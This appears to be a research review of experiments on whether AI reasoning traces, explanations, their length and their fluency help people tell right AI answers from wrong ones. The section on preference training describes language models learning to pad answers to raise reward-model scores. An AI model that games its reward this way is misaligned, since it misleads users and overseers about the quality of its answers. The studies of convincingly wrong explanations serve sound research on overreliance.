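In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, where finding the way out alone took much more effort, it reduced how often they did. The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with a written list of moves ("left, left, up, right"), and people had to match each move to the maze. People accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the highlighted path, and the list seemed no better than having no explanation.

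In another experiment, a bonus of 50 cents for each right answer led to less overreliance than a bonus of 1 cent. This is probably the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because the bonus changed only the reward. A highlighted path, by contrast, might help because people can't avoid noticing the error.

This account originally predicted that "as the effort to understand the explanation decreases, overreliance decreases." Fernandes and colleagues describe it as predicting the reverse, that effortful explanations reduce overreliance, and present their full-trace results as evidence against it. The confusion may come from a different line of research, also discussed by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which designers make people wait or think before they see the AI's help. That effort can reduce overreliance because users can't avoid it, whereas they can skip a long explanation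 and accept the answer.

The lower scores in the full-trace group fit this account, since checking a long argument about a law-school problem may take as much effort as solving the problem, which gives people little reason to check. But the trial also changed the model and the way people reached the answer, so the length of the text may not explain the lower scores. The maze experiments don't settle the question either, because they measured whether people accepted wrong answers, not what they read. A path through a wall is also much easier to spot than a flaw in a legal argument.

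The account also fits the scattered reports about traces. The Claude Code user mostly went back to the reasoning after a mistake, when $e$ was high, and the people who would double-check advice were thinking of cases where $V$ is high. The scroll data fits less well. People did scroll further through Overviews on health (52% on average) than on promotional codes (34%), but they scrolled furthest, by a small margin, through those on how to waterproof boots.

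If the account is right, people will have less reason to read reasoning text as models improve. When an AI is wrong one time in a hundred, checking an answer worth 50 cents gains the user at most half a cent on average. The AI would make fewer mistakes, but users would be less likely to catch each one unless checking took less effort or the stakes were higher.

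## Does reasoning text help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Reasoning text may help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they can't solve the problem themselves, but it also tends to make them more likely to accept the AI's answers overall. The most direct test is in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Its tables show that reasoning traces improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as two-sided explanations, which argue both for and against the AI's answer. The paper nevertheless concludes that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations improve this ability.

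### A test of five kinds of text

The researchers recruited high school graduates through Prolific and gave each person eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve but close enough to what they had studied that they could follow an explanation. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, all from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose reasoning text is public.

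Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and each misjudgment cost them $0.25 of a $2 bonus. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini in under 250 words;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued in up to 250 words that the answer was right, even when it was wrong;
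- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which V3 wrote up to 250 words for the answer and up to 250 against it.

This experiment is much smaller than the 559-person trial by Fernandes and colleagues, but it avoids two of the problems with that trial because every group saw answers from the same model and nobody had to press a button to reveal them.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | False trust |
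|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, someone who accepted answers at random would average 50%.

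### Do traces persuade without informing?

In this experiment, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If traces only persuaded people, they would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 21 points both with traces and with two-sided explanations.

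Two-sided explanations and summaries both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did. Traces did too, if a difference of 0.2 points on wrong answers counts. Palod and colleagues, however, write that only two-sided explanations had this effect. False trust was highest with the answer alone, although they write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, and the results include no significance tests. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. The other groups had the same limitation, so it seems more likely that the text gave them some useful information.

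The overall acceptance rates are a better argument for the researchers' view. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. People who saw traces accepted 64.5%, so traces seem to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, as well as better at telling right ones from wrong ones. One-sided explanations come closest to pure persuasion because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

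All of these differences are uncertain. The percentages imply that people accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 with the answer alone. That difference of about 7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +21 points. The comparison between two-sided explanations and traces is just as imprecise. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would take about 800 judgments on wrong answers in each condition, eight times as many as the researchers had.

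It is also unclear whether having any reasoning text is better than having none. Across the four kinds of text combined, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 12 points larger than with the answer alone, with an interval of about −4 to +27. These intervals treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The results weakly suggest that reasoning text is informative, but they can't show which kind is best.

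The two-sided explanations may also have been less informative than they sound. One problem asked for the value of this integral:

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx = \frac{\pi^2}{4}-2$$

The AI's answer was correct. The argument against it warned that someone could misapply the symmetry of the function, or get −1 instead of 1 in one step and end up with a different option. The AI had made neither mistake, but a reader who couldn't do the calculation would have had no way to know that.

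### Familiar problems and helpful explanations

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of the AI's answers they correctly judged as right or wrong, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
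| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

On problems they couldn't solve, people who saw only the answer were no better than chance at judging whether it was right. Traces, summaries and two-sided explanations each raised the share of correct judgments by 10 to 12 percentage points. Palod and colleagues say that two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident they can solve a problem. The results support this for problems people thought they might solve with more time, but traces did slightly better on both measures for problems people couldn't solve at all.

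People who said they knew the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. They judged the AI well when they saw only its answer, and noticeably worse when they also saw a full trace or a two-sided explanation. Perhaps the extra text led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. But this group may be very small (61.5%, for example, would fit 8 out of 13 or 16 out of 26), so the difference may be due to chance.

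After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83% of one-sided explanations, 72% of two-sided ones, 64% of summaries and 57% of traces. V3 had seen only the question and R1's answer, so the explanations people most often found helpful were not based on R1's reasoning.

The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts, which show how these ratings relate to how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each cell lists the acceptance rate for right answers, then the rate for wrong answers.

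| Text | When rated helpful | When rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 89%, 84% | 53%, 22% |
| Summary | 83%, 71% | 32%, 18% |
| One-sided explanation | 79%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73%, 45% | 52%, 50% |

People distinguished right answers from wrong ones quite well when they didn't find the trace helpful, but accepted nearly every answer when they did, so a trace that people like may be a reason for concern. Two-sided explanations had the opposite pattern, with people discriminating well when they liked the explanation. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for preferring two-sided explanations.

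Traces may have been useful mainly as a warning, if R1 wrote more confusing ones on questions it was more likely to get wrong. But people rated the text after judging the answer, and those who had just decided an answer was wrong might have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?* that people who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning, possibly because agreement made them read less critically.

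### How much does the AI's accuracy matter?

An AI that is wrong half the time makes scepticism look unusually good. Let $a$ be the share of the AI's answers that are right, $R$ the acceptance rate for right answers and $W$ the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The share of answers that users judge correctly is

$$aR + (1-a)(1-W)$$

With traces and an AI that is right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.46, or about 74%. The next table applies each group's acceptance rates to 100 answers from such an AI, 95 right and 5 wrong.

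| Shown with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers caught | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 2.3 | 60% |
| Full trace | 24 | 2.3 | 74% |
| Summary | 32 | 2.5 | 65% |
| One-sided explanation | 25 | 2.1 | 72% |
| Two-sided explanation | 31 | 2.7 | 67% |
| (Accepting everything) | 0 | 0 | 95% |

People did equally well with traces and two-sided explanations when the AI was right half the time, but here they do much better with traces. Accepting every answer without reading anything works better still, and it beats the judgments of people who saw traces whenever the AI is right more than about 65% of the time.

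The calculation assumes that the acceptance rates stay fixed, so it doesn't predict how people would behave with a better model. People who found that an AI was nearly always right would presumably accept more of its answers, and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The table does show that a company can't determine from an experiment with a 50% error rate which kind of text would serve its users best.

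The share of correct judgments also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. Compared with traces, two-sided explanations would lead people to reject nearly 20 more right answers for each extra wrong one they caught. That probably isn't worthwhile for everyday questions, but it could be if rejecting an answer only meant asking a colleague, while accepting a wrong one meant giving a patient the wrong drug.

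### An earlier test of two-sided explanations

The same trade-off appeared in an experiment with a more accurate AI. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them false, and asked which were true. Other people had written the claims, on topics such as Neptune's moons, to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

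There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claim, the second saw ten Wikipedia passages, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, with no overall verdict, and the fifth saw both the passages and the explanation. The researchers then separated the claims by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right about them.

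| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. The paper's subtitle refers to this finding when it says that language models help "except when they are convincingly wrong". But no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation. The verdict alone might have misled people nearly as often.

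Showing people arguments for both sides, rather than a one-sided explanation, raised their accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. ChatGPT was usually right, so overall accuracy works out to about 6 points lower with both arguments. Showing both would have raised overall accuracy only if ChatGPT had been right less than 60% of the time.

Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. When shown arguments for both sides, people most often chose the stronger case (42% of responses). In another 27%, they noticed that both sides led to the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to make the argument the researchers had asked for, which revealed that the other side was right. Readers may not get that clue from more capable models, which can probably argue convincingly for either side. GPT-3.5 could sometimes argue convincingly for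 a false claim too. To support one about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests the hypothesis that showing the case against an answer only to people who seem too trusting would reduce overreliance, while causing people to reject fewer right answers than if everyone saw it. A product using this approach would need a reliable way to tell when a user is too trusting.

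### Sources, contradictions and people's own knowledge

People may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have something to compare the answer with. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this by adding links to sources. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of which were right. Each participant saw right and wrong answers under four conditions: with only an explanation, with only three source links, with both, and with neither.

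| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3 |

Some of the differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. So the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

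Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They told ChatGPT which answer to justify, much as Palod and colleagues did for their one-sided explanations, and the effects were similar. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and wrong answers by 5 in Kim's study, and by 14 and 4 in Palod's. Acceptance of right answers rose more in both studies, so even one-sided explanations may carry some information about whether an answer is right, though neither study was precise enough to confirm this.

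Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway.

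Contradictions in an explanation can also help people spot a wrong answer. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. In the fact-checking experiment, contradictions were also the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's explanation.

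A flaw in the reasoning is a useful warning only if it tends to come with a wrong answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people answers to factual questions with either sound or flawed reasoning. In one example, the flawed reasoning placed Miami in California before correctly concluding that it isn't on the West Coast. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and still accepted 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The flaws made people reject more answers, but in cases like Miami the answer they rejected was right.

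People can still misjudge a solution when they can check its steps. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave people maths word problems with step-by-step solutions, half of which were wrong. Those who read the ordinary version judged 68% of the solutions correctly. No group saw the answers alone, so it's unclear whether the steps helped.

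People can also compare an answer with something they know and the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions, first alone and then with a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, participants also saw how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, the most important of the three factors behind the hiring decisions. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this information.

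People who saw only the recommendation agreed with it in 77% of these later decisions. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning agreed in 81% to 82%, although they had good grounds for overruling it. The extra information raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points without the reasoning and by 15 or 16 with it. Chen and colleagues argue that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. That may be partly right, but the reasoning had also made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room for improvement in the second.

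A smaller experiment found a benefit. Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2025), in *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display*, gave 84 people an AI assistant for analysing data. Showing its chain of thought helped people understand the data more accurately, and there were signs that this indirectly improved their performance. The results may differ because a data analyst can check the AI's steps against the data, whereas participants couldn't use Gemini's reasoning to work out how much weight to give a candidate's personality.

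## Does a longer explanation raise confidence by its length alone?

Longer explanations have made people more confident in an AI's answer without helping them judge whether it was right. It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from length itself, because longer explanations usually also give more reasons. No published experiment appears to have shown people reasoning traces that differ in length but not in content.

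The best-known evidence is from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the study, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

Some participants saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from high-school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They showed each model its own answer and asked for an explanation, so participants read post-hoc explanations, not reasoning traces.

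In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. The researchers told the model to say it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They also either set no limit on length, asked for as few words as possible, or removed the reasons, leaving only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The bare statements had a median of 9.

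People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident with short ones than with bare statements (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor of 25 means the data were 25 times more likely if there was a difference than if there was none. The stated certainty also strongly affected confidence, with Bayes factors over 100 at each step.

The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements on the AUC, a rank-based measure where 0.5 is guessing. The Bayes factor was 0.23, meaning the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

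However, this test made it hard to detect any benefit from longer text. The models said "sure" or "not sure" as instructed, whether or not they were likely to be right, and people took these words into account. That added noise to people's confidence and probably pushed the AUC towards 0.5 at every length. The AUC was about 0.6 with the default explanations in the first experiment.

### More words or better reasons?

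The short explanations were sometimes less accurate than the long ones. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. Its short "sure" explanation incorrectly stated that velocity is conserved in collisions, while the long version correctly referred to momentum. Someone who trusted the long versions more would therefore have had a good reason other than their length.

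Comparing a bare statement with a short explanation reveals even less about the effect of length, because only the explanation gives reasons. People may treat missing reasons as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional AI Theta, 28 participants said they had gone against its answer when it gave no explanation. The relevant comparison is therefore between short and long explanations, for which the evidence is weaker.

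All three models are old, and a current model would be less likely to contradict itself in a short explanation. The finding is about readers, so newer models don't invalidate it, but readers may have changed now that many more of them use chatbots.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's confidence with the model's. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen option. For trivia questions, it is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Users don't normally see either number.

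The calibration gap is how much worse people's confidence matches the AI's accuracy than the model's own confidence does. The researchers measured each match with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's AUC. It measures how much better the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones than people's confidence does.

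The researchers then tested whether both gaps would shrink if the explanations' wording matched the model's confidence. These explanations used "not sure" only when the model's confidence was low.

| | Model's own | People, default wording | People, matched wording | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.137 | 0.071 |
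| ECE, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.024 | −0.030 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

Lower ECE and higher AUC are better. Matching narrowed the discrimination gap for every model. With GPT-4o mini, people's confidence ended up better calibrated than the model's.

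The researchers simulated a system with matched wording by keeping only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. Nobody used such a system. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new questions. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, still better than with the default wording.

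Length could account for part of the improvement in calibration. The matched ratings came from explanations of all three lengths, and shorter text lowers people's confidence, which improves calibration when they are overconfident. But a third experiment, with 81 people, suggests that wording accounted for most of the improvement. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, with no instruction about length, and matching the rewritten explanations to the models' confidence produced similar gains (AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689).

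Better confidence didn't lead to better decisions. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording didn't make their answers more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the subjects to do better, even when they had reason to doubt the AI.

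### Later experiments on length

The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of length in reasoning text. One group read a single argument condensed from Gemini's reasoning, and another read the same argument followed by two more. In the published example, these texts are about 60 and 180 words long. In the second half of the experiment, the two groups agreed with the AI almost equally often (81.3% with the shorter text and 81.7% with the longer one).

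Showing any reasoning raised agreement, but tripling both the words and the arguments made almost no further difference. This is evidence against a large effect of length on agreement, though confidence might still have risen without changing what people decided. Participants also made 40 of these decisions in a row, and some may have stopped reading the later arguments.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a medium length works best. The researchers asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 explanations of 42 to 150 words, seven of which reached a wrong conclusion. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short explanations, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But the researchers sorted the explanations into three length groups afterwards instead of setting the lengths themselves. Each group had only two or three wrong explanations on average,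 so the higher rate for medium ones could reflect which errors were easiest to spot. The researchers recommend a follow-up with versions of 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of 407 people, answer length didn't predict how much their confidence changed. But the experiment wasn't designed to vary length, and its main manipulation added only 21 words per answer.

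*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner test, using text written by people. The researchers took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding useful information, for instance by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the review's own summary. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version.

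The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, and the originals averaged 3.73. Padding had the largest effect on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should (0.83 points on a five-point scale) and the smallest on ratings of whether the reviewer had understood the paper (0.25 points). So length alone can raise even expert readers' ratings. But rating a review's quality is different from deciding whether an answer is true, and these experts might have been harder to sway if they had been looking for a mistake.

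### What a dose-response test would need

In medicine, a dose-response test gives people different amounts of the same drug to see whether the effect grows with the dose. A similar test of explanation length would use one model and one set of traces. Researchers would use software to turn each trace into versions of several fixed lengths, perhaps 50, 150, 450 and 1,350 words, and check that every version had the same steps, mistakes and conclusion. They would assign lengths at random, include plenty of wrong answers, and present the answer identically each time. They would also need to keep the waiting time the same for every length. Chen and colleagues displayed their text at 20 words a second, so a 180-word version took about six seconds longer to appear than a 60-word one.

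*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes an experiment that could be repeated with people, although its readers were AI models. A model rewrote the steps of each correct solution at four levels of wordiness, averaging 19 to 285 words on school maths problems. Another version added fluent filler to the shortest text until it was as long as the longest. With human readers, the filler version would show whether people respond to fuller explanations of each step or just to the amount of text.

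The analysis could be simple. Let $L$ be the length of a version divided by the length of the shortest one, and fit one line for right answers and another for wrong ones:

$$\text{confidence}_{\text{right}} = a_1 + b_1\log_2 L \qquad \text{confidence}_{\text{wrong}} = a_0 + b_0\log_2 L$$

Each $b$ is the change in confidence when the text doubles in length. If people respond only to length, $b_1$ and $b_0$ will be positive and equal. If both are 2 percentage points, for example, a text eight times as long will raise confidence by 6 points whether the answer is right or wrong. If longer text helps people judge the answer, $b_1$ will be larger than $b_0$.

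This design wouldn't explain the difference between full traces and summaries in the 559-person trial, because a summary leaves out steps. Explaining that difference would require a second set of versions, shortened by dropping steps.

### How a preference for length can feed back into training

Companies often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common version assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

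$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the longer one scores about 0.2 higher. The bonus is small but applies to every question, so a model can learn to raise its score by writing more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may be why models' explanations are more convincing than they should be, though they didn't test the idea.

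Preferred answers in training data tend to be longer. *OASST-ETC Dataset* used pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection, and the chosen answers had significantly more words than the rejected ones. The reported effect size is very large (d = 3.37), but it measures how consistent the difference was across the 24 participants' sets of answers, and groups of three participants drew on the same set. It doesn't mean that people nearly always chose the longer answer. The researchers also picked the most contrasting pair for each prompt and took the preference labels from the original collection. Eye-tracking showed no sign that preferred answers held participants' attention better, since they spent slightly more time per word on the rejected ones.

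People may choose longer answers because they contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 argument, from the research behind the AdapAlpaca benchmark, that this is the main reason longer answers win comparisons. AI judges respond to both length and information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three AI judges tended to prefer answers padded with filler, but they also picked a complete answer over a cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

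*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer longer answers when the content stays the same. The study had GPT-4o lengthen answers to 100 real user questions and "change *nothing* else". People preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time, which matches 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear verdict. Four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average.

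This result supports the reply, because people mostly rejected extra words that added nothing. It also shows how a reward model can come to favor padding even when people dislike it. If longer answers usually contain more, the model can learn to score length instead of content. The problem seems fixable, since the reward models' preference for longer answers fell by about 15 percentage points after the researchers trained them on 1,000 examples in which the padded answer lost.

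Not all reward models favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on maths problems. One, based on the older DeBERTa model, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise.

Padding lowered people's opinion of the AI answers but raised experts' opinion of the peer reviews. One likely reason is that Bharadwaj's raters saw both versions side by side, which makes padding easy to notice, while each of Goldberg's evaluators saw only one. Chatbot users also normally see only one answer, so padding may impress them even if they would reject it in a direct comparison.

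## Why can fluent text make people feel they understand?

Someone who sees only one explanation may judge it partly by how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and they have long argued that people mistake it for truth, understanding or skill. This could explain why reasoning text raises trust without raising scores, but there is little evidence that it does. The best-known attempt to use the idea was to make text harder to read so that people would think more carefully, and it has failed in repeated tests.

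### How ease becomes confidence

Familiar words, clear print or a tidy order can make a text easy to take in. Readers notice the ease but often not its cause, so they attribute it to whatever they are judging at the time. A reader judging whether a claim is true may take the ease as a sign of truth, one judging whether they understand the claim may take it as a sign of understanding, and one using the text to solve a problem may conclude that they are doing well.

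Alter and Oppenheimer (2009) brought much of the early evidence together in *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* and argued that very different kinds of ease have similar effects. People are more likely to believe a statement when the print is clear, the words are easy to pronounce or the topic is already on their minds. Schwarz (2020) reviewed how feelings of ease affect judgments of truth, trust, risk, popularity and beauty, and treated these feelings as information that people use alongside the content.

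In an earlier review, Schwarz argued that people need a "naive theory", an everyday belief about what ease indicates, to draw a conclusion from a feeling of ease. One such belief is "I find things easy to follow when I understand them". On this account, a reader who attributes the ease to large print would draw no conclusion from it about the content.

Ease can be a sensible clue. Suppose that people who are right explain themselves clearly 80% of the time, and people who are wrong do so 40% of the time. If a reader starts out undecided, a clear explanation justifies raising their confidence from 50% to 67%:

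$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

Now suppose that a language model writes clearly 95% of the time, whether or not it is right. The same calculation gives a clear answer a 50% chance of being right, so readers can't use clarity to judge the model's answers. Readers who have learned from experience with people that clarity is a good sign will be too confident in the model.

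The effect of ease may also depend on what readers want to believe. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease makes people value something more when it helps them reach a belief they prefer, and less when it leads to an unwelcome one. If so, someone hoping their answer was right might not like a fluent explanation of why it was wrong.

### Overrating one's own understanding

People overestimate how well they understand things even when they haven't just read about them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of them, participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question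 that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works. They probably want to know how to connect their phone, not how short-range radio operates. Someone who knows how to connect the phone may feel that they also know how the radio operates.

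Reasoning text might encourage a similar mistake, because someone can follow each sentence of an argument without seeing whether the argument works. Rozenblit and Keil's result shows that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. But it doesn't show that fluent text produces the feeling, because their participants gave their inflated ratings before they read anything.

There is better evidence that watching someone else perform can make people overrate their own ability. According to Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done*, Kardas and O'Brien found that people who repeatedly watched others perform a skill thought they had become better at it, but their ability hadn't improved. Reading a model's reasoning is a little like watching an expert, though a reader can stop and test a step more easily than someone watching a video can.

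Outside help, like fluent text, can make people overestimate their own abilities. In *Harder Than You Think* (2021), Fisher and Oppenheimer reported eight experiments with 2,440 people on why people fail to notice how much they rely on outside help. In both memory and problem-solving tasks, participants judged their own abilities more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to get it.

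This paper tested outside help, not the fluency of explanations, although Fernandes and colleagues cite it as evidence that fluent explanations inflate people's sense of understanding. It suggests that people in their 559-person trial may instead have overestimated their scores because they lost track of how much of the work the AI had done. This could happen with a bare answer as easily as with a long reasoning trace, and all three groups did overestimate their scores.

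### Explanations with no content

An explanation may also persuade people even when it gives no information. Researchers call this a placebic explanation, after the placebo in medicine. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in which a stranger asked to go ahead of someone at a photocopier. The stranger gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). The favour counted as small if the stranger had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

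| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

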